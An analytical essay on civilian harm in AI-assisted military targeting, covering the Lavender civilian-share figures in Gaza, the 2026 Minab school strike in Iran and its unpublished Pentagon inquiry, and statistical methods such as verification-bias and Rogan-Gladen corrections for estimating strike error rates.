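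(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 = 83%

The headline of Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) overstates what the reported data show, because they count only dead fighters. The calculation treats everyone not on the list of dead fighters as a civilian, but the reporters' own intelligence sources said the list was incomplete. It leaves out fighters whose bodies nobody could identify and people who fought without formally joining either group. A list drawn from captured documents may also miss recent recruits, and American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war. Each omission would make the civilian share too high.

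Other errors could make the civilian share too low. The ministry had probably missed many deaths, and if most of those people were civilians, the true share would be higher. The sources said the list leaves out Hamas politicians, such as mayors, whom Israel regards as lawful targets. Counting them as fighters would lower the share, but they are normally civilians under the law, so this objection is about who counts as a fighter.

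Israeli officials had publicly given much higher numbers of dead fighters. Those numbers would mean that civilians made up a smaller share of the same death toll.

| Fighters killed | Where the number comes from | Implied civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Named people recorded as certainly dead | 86% |
| 8,900 | Named people recorded as certainly or probably dead | 83% |
| 17,000 | Estimate by the army's Southern Command, late 2024 | 68% |
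| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli research centre, June 2025 | 57% |

The Southern Command estimate is several months older than the death toll, so its civilian percentage is somewhat too high. Even so, the civilian share is above half in every row. Israel would have had to kill about 26,500 fighters by May 2025 for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's claim of about one civilian for each fighter to be true.

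The evidence for the larger estimates is also weaker. A security source said that the army's early figures relied largely on commanders reporting how many "terrorists" they had killed. Haaretz examined one division's claim of 200 and found that only ten could be verified as Hamas members. In the database, by contrast, a specific piece of intelligence supports each death recorded as certain. Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials privately gave a similar figure, about 6,500 by December 2024, though they had a motive to play down their losses.

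The IDF's first statement did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, the IDF asked to rephrase its reply and called the figures incorrect, but did not give its own. The 83 per cent is an estimate and is probably somewhat too high as a share of the ministry's count, but the evidence for a large civilian majority is strong.

None of these percentages is an error rate for Lavender, since they include people killed by ground troops, people killed in strikes on buildings and people who died beside a correctly identified fighter. The reporters obtained only totals from the database, but the names would be more useful to a reviewer. An investigator could match them with strike logs and the ministry's records of the dead to find out, for each house, whether the targeted man had died there and who had died with him.

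## The Minab school strike of 2026: stale data, an AI platform and an unpublished inquiry

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in the country's south-east. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody has claimed that the victims were fighters, whereas the argument over Lavender in Gaza was largely about who counted as one. The disputes over Minab are about whose missiles they were, how many people died, what American staff knew about the building and how far AI contributed to the mistake. The US military had evidence of its responsibility within a week and an investigator's report by April, but it did not publish the findings.

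### From naval base to primary school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than ten years before the strike. It stood inside the old compound's outer walls, but a wall separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. Officials also told the New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school, though it is not clear exactly when the school opened.

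By 2026 it was easy to discover that the building was a school. Colourful murals lined the schoolyard, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. More than 30 Iranian schools share its name and serve families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some of the pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the city, but all were civilians.

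News of the bombing of Tehran reached the school after 9.40 am, and staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son, headed to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran puts the attack between 10.30 and 11.30. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The mission found that one missile struck the school's lower floor and another soon afterwards struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit the school.

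### Who counted the dead

| Who gave the figure | People killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, that evening | At least 108 | Estimated from the bodies they had, and probably too low |
| Iranian state media | About 150, then 168 | In one version, 168 children and 14 adults |
| The Minab prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
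| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 names, of which 123 are children's |
| The UN mission | At least 156 | Mostly children |
| US senators, July 2026 | About 175 | About 120 of them children |

The doctors' estimate comes from a Minab resident who spoke to Associated Press. The prosecutor's breakdown is in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), and the senators' figure is in *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

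Neither Airwars nor the prosecutor found more than 123 dead children, so the reported figure of 168 is almost certainly wrong. Someone may have mistaken the total death toll for the number of children. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many news outlets described the school as a girls' school.

The counts from Airwars and the prosecutor nearly agree, but they are not fully independent. Iran shut down the internet on the day of the attack and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for speaking to outsiders, so Airwars had to work from material that emerged under those conditions. The Iranian government also used the deaths for propaganda, putting the number 168 on its football team's pins and in the name of its negotiating team. The prosecutor's figure is lower than 168, which gives some reason to trust it, because an official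 who wanted to help the campaign would hardly have published a lower number.

Limits on commercial satellite images of the war zone made outside checks even harder. They had less effect on research into the school's history, because older images were already in archives, and the Associated Press could still count at least five damaged buildings in the compound from above. The limits would hinder researchers more at less famous sites, where an image taken soon after the strike may be the only evidence that anything happened.

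### From "done by Iran" to an American finding

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* (Lowell) traces his claim to an early US intelligence assessment that the missile might be Iranian, which officials dismissed almost immediately. When Trump made the claim, Reuters (2026) had already reported that the United States was probably responsible. On 9 March he said Iran had Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles that seemed to have hit the compound.

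Researchers outside Iran tested the claim with public evidence. An Iranian news agency had released a video of a missile diving almost vertically into the compound. Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, worked out that the video was filmed from a construction site opposite the base. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites munitions experts who said that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

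The video is strong evidence that the United States attacked the compound, but it does not show whether the school was the target or a missile went astray. The UN mission concluded from direct hits on the centre of the school that the building "was the intended point of impact". A single stray missile might have landed there by chance, but two are much harder to explain that way. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the mission's conclusion as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. That is accurate if it means that the staff aimed at the building, though they may have thought it was still part of the base.

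On 11 March the New York Times reported a preliminary finding by US military investigators that the United States was at fault. Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the error to the Washington Post (2026). Two Israeli officials told the Post that nobody had discussed or cross-checked the target with Israel's military. Rona (2026) wrote later that month in *The Iranian School Strike* that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but the finding had come from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had said publicly that it was investigating.

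Trump had said, "Whatever the report shows, I'm willing to live with that report" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. In June Trump said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose, but he also said, "I don't think it was us." In July he was less definite than his own investigators had been in March. He accepted that old intelligence might have been to blame, then suggested without evidence that satellite pictures of American missile fragments could be "AI generated".

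The UN mission published its findings in September. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the mission had asked to meet US officials and received no reply. The mission also blamed the United States for an attack the same day on a sports hall in Lamerd, where 22 people died. Central Command denies carrying out that attack, so responsibility for it is still disputed. At Minab, the leaks, the video and the military's own early assessments agree, leaving no serious doubt that the missiles were American.

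### An old entry and a note in another system

The US military chose the building from a target database that still listed it as part of the naval base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry.

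Accounts differ on what the analyst found. The Decoder reported that the analyst flagged changes, while a US official told Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The difference matters because a report that the building was a school should have taken it off the target list at once, while a report of a change such as a new wall would have given a reviewer a reason to look again.

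The military reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019. If the published dates are right, Iran had already separated the building from the base by then. The old images may therefore have shown enough to raise doubts, and the analyst may have been looking at similar ones. Newer images would have helped, but someone also had to ask why a naval building would have its own entrance and a playground wall covered in murals.

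A seven-year-old picture would have been about 14 times the age limit in the 2009 rules for collateral damage estimates. Those rules may have changed since, and the limit applied to the search for civilians near a target, not to the identification of the target. But if planners had searched for civilians at Minab using recent images, they should have seen a school where they intended the missile to hit.

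The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old, so American staff had good reason to know that an entry could be badly out of date.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings, in important databases, that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes these as alerts in the platform where staff developed targets. Two of the sources said that the commanders wanted to save time in the rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the school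 strike.

As far as the published accounts show, those warnings concerned the age of the information. Nobody has reported that a commander was alerted that this building was a school. The accounts also do not show whether anyone sent the target for vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies outside the command. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

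A no-strike list that included the school could also have stopped the attack. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that cuts to the center ended its work on updating it. The cuts did not cause the original error, which was years older, but they may have removed one of the last chances to catch it.

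### A thousand targets in a day

The Decoder reported that Maven, which had Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days. Airwars found that the campaign's opening days involved more sites than the start of any other recent American or Israeli campaign it had examined, including Gaza.

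The number of targets alone is not enough to conclude that checking was impossible, because how many people did this work is not public. A thousand suggestions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for a single officer to review seriously. Forty officers working in parallel around the clock would have had almost an hour for each, which is plenty of time to look at a recent picture of a building.

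The school could have been checked before the day of the strike. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine describes the targets for the opening strikes as "preselected lists" and writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Lack of time is a weak excuse because the school was a fixed building and the United States chose when to start the war.

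### The dispute over Maven

In March, Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI for the strike. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site it had identified long before. Just Security reported that the preliminary inquiry was considering whether an AI-assisted system had caused the error, but that officials thought this unlikely. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that, despite early reports, a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target.

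In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the inquiry listed overreliance on Maven among several failures, and that some staff had expected the platform to flag stale data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the inquiry, in its unpublished findings, blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI.

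These accounts can all be true. An old database entry can be the source of the mistake, as Semafor's sources suggested, and people can fail to catch it because they trust the software that displays it. The officials in the inquiry could also draw on interviews with those involved, which had barely begun in March. But "overreliance on AI" would be a convenient finding for senior commanders if they had personally decided to bypass the warnings. The published report would need to specify which decisions people left to Maven and why they thought Maven would make them.

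Palantir's reply is reasonable but incomplete. A company that supplies a platform cannot be expected to know what every building in Iran is for, but the platform's designers decide whether a user sees the date of an entry, whether an old entry looks different from a new one and whether someone can approve a target without opening its file. If Maven presented a seven-year-old identification in the same way as one from the previous week, that was a fault in the software, even though the data came from the DIA.

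The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are also in tension, because it is odd that commanders were bypassing warnings about old data if staff were relying on Maven to flag it. Perhaps the warnings appeared in another program, or reached commanders but not the people preparing the targets. Investigators could settle this with a replay, running the same version of the software on the preserved inputs to see whether it produces the same output. If a warning appears on the screen, the staff had one; otherwise, they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that someone had checked the entry.

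### What "caused by AI" could mean

One way to test the claim is to ask, for each step that led to the strike, what would have happened if that step had been different. The answers below are judgments based on the published accounts.

| Step | Change | Would it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note | The analyst's tool passes it to the target database | Probably, if someone then corrected the entry |
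| Later reviews of the target | A reviewer studies a recent image or looks up the site | Almost certainly |
| The no-strike list | Someone adds the school | Probably, if the planners checked the list |
| Maven's display | It marks the entry as years old | Uncertain, since commanders reportedly bypassed similar warnings |
| Maven's checks | It compares each target with public maps and reports a school | Probably, if anyone read the alert |
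| Approval | Commanders order a fresh check of old targets | Probably |
| The whole campaign | US forces use no AI | Uncertain, since the wrong entry would still have existed |

No published evidence supports the strongest version of the claim that AI caused the strike, which is that the software mistook a school for a naval building. People had classified the building years earlier, and an attacker could have used a paper map and the same coordinates to strike it.

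A weaker version is that Maven allowed the military to attack so many targets that staff stopped checking them properly. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole but less persuasive for Minab. The Guard's navy was a top target and the compound was about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so the compound would probably have been on a much shorter target list too. A slower campaign might still have saved the children by giving someone time to act on the warnings.

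In the most credible version, staff stopped checking targets because they trusted the software. Patriot crews in 2003 had little besides the computer's classification to go on, whereas the staff preparing targets in Iran could have consulted satellite images, business listings and their own colleagues. If they skipped those checks because they assumed Maven had done them, the platform contributed to the deaths even if it misidentified nothing. To establish this, investigators would need to know what the staff had learned in training and whether they had checked old targets more carefully before they had Maven.

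More automation might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person for review. That would probably have worked at Minab, where the school was publicly listed. It would help less with a building whose new use nobody had put online, and a commander in a hurry could still ignore its alerts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, held the command responsible, telling the newspaper it had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

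### Ignored warnings and recklessness

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It wrote that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

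Recklessness, unlike carelessness, requires awareness of the risk. The visible signs of a school are good evidence of carelessness, because they show what the staff would have found if they had looked, but they do not prove that anyone realised the building might be civilian. The warnings reported by CNN are stronger evidence of recklessness, because a commander who bypasses a warning has at least had a chance to learn of the risk.

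How serious was the risk, though? In this invented example, 200 targets carry a warning about old data, and 2 per cent of the buildings on such a list have become civilian. A commander looking at any one target could be 98 per cent confident that it was still military. But the list would contain about four civilian buildings, and the chance that it contained at least one would be:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.98

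The commander who waived all 200 warnings would almost certainly hit something civilian. At one hour per target, 25 analysts could have rechecked the whole list in an eight-hour day. A lawyer for the commander would ask about the risk at the school, while a prosecutor would ask about the decision to waive the warnings. The prosecutor's approach seems better if commanders really did bypass the warnings in a single decision, because it examines the choice they made.

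Even so, the legal case against an individual is uncertain. Cox (2021) argues in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* that international tribunals have accepted recklessness for war crimes only in limited conditions. Additional Protocol I makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm, which is a higher standard than recklessness. A defence lawyer could also object that the attack was not indiscriminate, since the staff aimed at a particular building that they believed was military. The mission's answer is that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to confirm that the building was a military objective.

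A court would also have to identify a person with the necessary state of mind. The analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the target. The staff who revalidated it may never have seen the analyst's note, and the commanders who bypassed the warnings may not have known that the list included this building. The mission could attribute recklessness to "the US", but a prosecutor cannot combine what different people knew and attribute all of it to one defendant.

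Rona points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. The United States could therefore have broken its duty to take precautions even if no individual was guilty of a crime. Proving such a breach requires much less evidence about what people were thinking. If it was feasible to look at a recent picture of a building before attacking it, and nobody did, the violation is fairly clear.

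### The report that nobody outside could read

The military seems to have discovered its mistake quickly. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that, according to officials in the inquiry, the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in that claim. An American official was more cautious, telling the Associated Press that the military knew at once that it had carried out strikes nearby but needed time to verify that it had hit a school.

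*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that analysts completed the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States had hit the school. After a notable strike, the DIA would almost always carry out a third stage, a study of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

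Cohen's sources thought senior leaders were trying to limit the damage. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the DIA's director had later lost his job. A US official said instead that the Pentagon had wanted an independent investigation to replace the third stage, because the agencies involved in the strike should not be examining it.

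The official had a point, because the DIA runs the target database and would have been reviewing the consequences of its own outdated entry. But the Pentagon did not apply the same principle to the independent report. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings in April. They then went to Central Command, whose forces had carried out the strike and which still had them in July. Its officers had also restricted access to the interviews, so people still planning attacks on Iran could not easily learn what had gone wrong.

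The expected publication date kept changing. In March Hegseth promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox 5 DC, *Iran girls school bombing*). On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June NBC News reported that the Pentagon might classify the findings (reposted by Reader Supported News as *Pentagon*). Hegseth now said they would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account in July, and a draft Senate defence bill included a threat to withhold most of Hegseth's travel budget.

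The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That could justify a longer wait for the full report, especially the parts about the database, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not confirm whose missiles had hit the school. In 2021 the Pentagon admitted the Kabul mistake within 19 days, without waiting for the second investigation.

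On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report had already been almost finished for months. There was no sign of a published version by early December 2026, more than nine months after the strike. In July, Kaine had asked Hegseth how analysts could report doubts about a target and what happened to a target once they did. Those questions apply to every other old entry in the database, and the Pentagon could answer them without addressing who was to blame at Minab.

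## Checking thousands of strikes by sample

The Minab inquiry dealt with one building in a campaign of thousands of strikes. The journalist Brian Hudson writes in Foreign Policy In Focus that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. Shafaq News reported in *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave an official total of more than 13,000 targets. One strike can hit several targets, so reviewers have to decide whether to count strikes or targets before they can work out an error rate.

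The most basic measure is how often a strike hit a person or object that was not a lawful target. Such a strike counts as an error even if the people who ordered it made a reasonable mistake.

### The cost of reviewing every strike

Assume that a careful review takes 40 hours. This is a guess, but it would give a reviewer time to collect the target folder and video, compare satellite pictures and telephone a few witnesses. Reviewing the whole campaign would take:

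13,500 × 40 = 540,000 hours

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 300 person-years, so 100 reviewers would need three years. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that after three weeks of the war US forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day (cited in Al-Monitor, 2026). Keeping up with that pace would take 12,000 to 20,000 hours of review a day, or 1,500 to 2,500 people each working eight hours every day.

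A military with more than a million people in uniform could find 100 reviewers, but the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who do this work. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the center shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. Those nine would need 33 years to review the campaign. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that officials do not let them investigate major incidents such as Minab.

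Military researchers had expected a large war to overwhelm case-by-case review. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues concluded in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) that commands would probably have to assess harm "at the macro level", meaning across a campaign. A later study for the center reached a similar conclusion. This approach is sensible, but a campaign-wide estimate still requires someone to examine individual strikes, and the result depends heavily on which strikes they choose.

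### Reviewing only the complaints

Militaries usually wait for a report of harm before reviewing a strike. In this invented example, 540 of the 13,500 strikes, or 4 per cent, are errors. The military receives complaints about 400 strikes, including 200 of the errors, and its reviewers judge all 400 correctly.

Half of the strikes the reviewers examined were errors, but the 200 errors they found were only 1.5 per cent of all strikes in the campaign. Both percentages are calculated correctly, so a critic could quote 50 per cent and a spokesman 1.5 per cent. The true error rate was 4 per cent, which neither could work out from the complaint files.

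This selective verification also distorts trends. If a government shuts down the internet, as Iran did, and complaints fall by half, the military's measured error rate may fall by half even though its strikes are no more accurate. Reviewing only complaints can still be the best way to find particular errors, because neighbours often know things the attackers don't.

### Reviewing the riskiest strikes

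Reviewers could instead start with the strikes that seem most likely to have gone wrong. CNA (2024) analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm and identified four types of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce harm. A reviewer could look for signs of these in the files, such as old imagery or an approval that took seconds.

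Caine said that 4,000 of the targets in Iran were "dynamic", meaning that US forces engaged them in real time. Suppose reviewers treat these as the risky group and pick 150 of them at random, plus 150 of the other 9,500 strikes. They find 12 errors among the dynamic targets (8 per cent) and three among the rest (2 per cent). It would be wrong to add these up and report 15 errors in 300, or 5 per cent, because the reviewers deliberately examined too many dynamic targets. They have to weight each group by its size:

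(4,000 × 0.08 + 9,500 × 0.02) ÷ 13,500 = 3.8%

The weighting works only if reviewers choose at random within each group. If they examine only dynamic targets, they learn nothing about the others, and they would have missed the strike on the Minab school, which was a fixed target. Any ranking by risk depends on assumptions about how strikes go wrong, so it makes sense to reserve some review time for strikes that look ordinary.

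### Targets that nobody struck

Even a perfect review of every strike would cover only half of the possible outcomes.

| | Lawful target | Not a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| Struck | Correct strike | Wrong strike |
| Rejected or never noticed | Wrong rejection or missed threat | Correct decision not to strike |

Reviewers who look only at strikes can estimate what share were wrong, but not how many real threats the staff missed or how well they recognised civilian buildings. A commander who introduces a stricter check may see the number of wrong strikes fall without knowing whether the check also prevented strikes on a hundred missile launchers.

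Doctors have the same difficulty with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men below it. The medical term for this is verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that when researchers verify only the positive results, the test appears to miss fewer cases than it really does. A company that tested its targeting software only against targets the software had flagged could make the same mistake and believe the software missed almost nothing.

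Computer scientists call a closely related problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have turned up in court. If the judge also noticed something that is not in the file, researchers can generally establish only a range for the answer without further assumptions, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026).

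Reviewers can fill the gap with struck targets that resemble the rejected ones only if such targets exist. If officers always reject hospitals, there are no struck hospitals to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard adjustments often fail even when the decision-maker had no hidden information.

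If one officer approves 80 per cent of targets and another approves only 50 per cent of similar ones, the first officer's extra strikes may give some idea of what the second rejected. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for other fields, but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. In war, those assumptions would probably fail whenever commanders gave the hardest targets to their most careful officers.

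Nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but later intelligence may show whether a rejected building was a barracks. Reviewers could therefore check a random sample of rejected targets as well as the strikes. Medical researchers did something similar in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*. They gave a confirmatory heart scan to every child who screened positive and to a random sample of those who screened negative, then used statistics to estimate the results for the rest. Sampling rejected targets would work better for buildings than for cars, which would usually have driven away before anyone checked.

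### A random sample with unresolved cases

Reviewers could estimate the error rate among the strikes by drawing 300 at random from the full list. Reviewing them at 40 hours each would take 12,000 hours, or less than seven person-years. If the reviewers could resolve every case and found 12 errors, they would estimate the rate at 4 per cent. The margin of error would be about two percentage points either way, because a different random sample of 300 might have given a slightly different result.

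In a war, reviewers will not resolve every case. Suppose they sample 300 strikes, prove that 12 were errors, establish that 228 hit lawful targets, and cannot decide about the other 60. Perhaps a building is gone and the neighbours have fled, or the military and the relatives disagree about a dead man's job. The sample's error rate is then between 4 per cent (12 ÷ 300), if none of the 60 was an error, and 24 per cent (72 ÷ 300), if all of them were.

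A larger sample reduces the sampling error but does not narrow this gap. If reviewers examine 3,000 strikes and the same proportions hold, they will have 120 proven errors and 600 unresolved cases, and the limits will still be 4 and 24 per cent.

| Sample | Limits from unresolved cases | Approximate limits with sampling error added |
|---|---|---|
| 300 strikes | 4% to 24% | 2% to 29% |
| 3,000 strikes | 4% to 24% | 3% to 26% |

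Reviewers who want to report a single number could leave out the unresolved cases and report 12 errors in 240, or 5 per cent. This figure is probably too low, because errors inside collapsed buildings are both common and hard to prove, which would make errors more frequent among the unresolved strikes than among the others. Reviewers could also count every unresolved case as correct, which gives the lowest possible figure. Official American casualty counts have a similar bias, because the Department of Defense leaves out reports that do not meet its "more likely than not" test.

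Investigators would do better to spend the extra time on the unresolved cases. Suppose they choose 20 of the 60 at random, visit the sites or find the families, and establish that six were errors. That is 30 per cent, which suggests about 18 errors among the 60 and 30 in the whole sample, or 10 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 15 per cent, even before counting the sampling error in the original 300. But that range is still much narrower than 4 to 24 per cent, and getting it would take far less work than reviewing another 2,700 strikes.

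The military would also need a complete list of strikes to sample from. To study AI's contribution, it would need that list to record which strikes used AI. Airwars reported that Central Command cannot tell which strikes did, so the command could not draw separate samples of strikes with and without AI.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers may be wrong even about the cases they think they have resolved. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease surveys, where the test is imperfect. Applied to strikes, it is:

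estimated error rate = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the share of strikes that reviewers call errors. Se, or sensitivity, is the probability that they call a real error an error. Sp, or specificity, is the probability that they do not call a correct strike an error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula by noting that p is made up of real errors that the test detects and false alarms:

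p = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

In the sample of 300, p is 4 per cent. This counts the 60 unresolved strikes as ones that reviewers did not call errors, so Se has to allow for errors left unresolved as well as errors wrongly cleared. If we assume that Se is 50 per cent, the answer depends mostly on how often reviewers call a correct strike an error.

| Specificity (Sp) | Estimated error rate | Errors in 13,500 strikes |
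|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0% | 1,080 |
| 99% | 6.1% | About 830 |
| 98% | 4.2% | About 560 |
| 97% | 2.1% | About 290 |
| 96% | 0% | 0 |

With a specificity of 99 per cent, about 18 of the 300 strikes were errors. The reviewers found nine and wrongly added three correct strikes, which makes 12. With a specificity of 96 per cent, they would produce 12 false alarms even if every strike had been correct, so the estimate falls to zero. (Zero is below the earlier limit of 4 per cent because that limit took the 12 proven errors as certain.)

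Officers and human rights groups often argue about Se and Sp without using those terms. Officers who complain that frightened witnesses describe dead fighters as civilians are saying that specificity is low. Human rights groups complain that investigators never visit the site, which amounts to saying that sensitivity is low. Both complaints may be right, and a difference of a few percentage points in specificity can change the estimated number of errors in a campaign from hundreds to none.

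To measure specificity, reviewers need strikes they already know were correct. If they test themselves on 100 of these, they should expect one false alarm if their specificity is 99 per cent and four if it is 96 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Edwards and colleagues had this difficulty with an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Correcting for test errors reduced the estimated infection rate from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, but they had estimated specificity from only 32 people, and the corrected rate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the rate itself.

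The correction also becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. The aerial-video assessments in Afghanistan that McNerney and colleagues cited missed 19 of 21 cases, a sensitivity of about 10 per cent. If reviewers recognised targeting errors at the same rate, with a specificity of 99 per cent, the corrected rate would rise from 6 to 33 per cent. That figure would not be credible, but it would be a good reason to find better evidence before doing more statistics.

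### Why agreement can mislead

A second reviewer helps if the two make mistakes independently. Suppose each catches half of the real errors and wrongly flags 4 per cent of correct strikes as errors. If the military counts a strike as an error only when both say so, false alarms fall to 0.16 per cent, but the reviewers catch only a quarter of the real errors. If one reviewer's verdict is enough, they catch three-quarters, but false alarms rise to almost 8 per cent. The military could reasonably require both to agree before it publishes a finding of error, and investigate further when either reviewer reports one.

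Reviewers are unlikely to make independent mistakes when they all read the same intelligence. Suppose that in half of the 540 errors in the invented campaign, the target file itself is wrong and contains nothing to reveal the mistake, and that each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the other 270 errors. One reviewer would find 216 errors and two would find about 259, but no number of reviewers could find more than 270, because they would all judge the strikes based on the faulty files to be correct.

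The check on Lavender may have had this weakness. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* makes a similar point about medicine, where two people reading the same images are likely to reach highly correlated findings. A target file is weaker evidence than a heart scan, because the scan shows the patient's heart while the file mostly records what the attackers believed. A strike review would gain more from giving one person the military file and another the witness accounts and recent satellite images, and having them not discuss the case until both had reached a conclusion.

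### AI as a sorting tool

AI tools could reduce the work by translating social media posts, matching them with strike logs, finding old imagery and comparing targets with public maps. The Pentagon already has the computing power. Its staff used about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day in Maven during the war, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. If each target file ran to 100,000 tokens, software could read all 13,500 files using less than a tenth of that daily total.

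The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence has built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse information about civilians and their surroundings during operations. In an exercise, staff using it with Maven validated this information in 97 per cent less time. The Department of War's description of the tool does not include judging reports of casualties and gives no accuracy figure, so the same reduction cannot be assumed to apply to the 540,000 hours. Software might find a witness's telephone number in seconds, but staff would still need time to gain the witness's trust.

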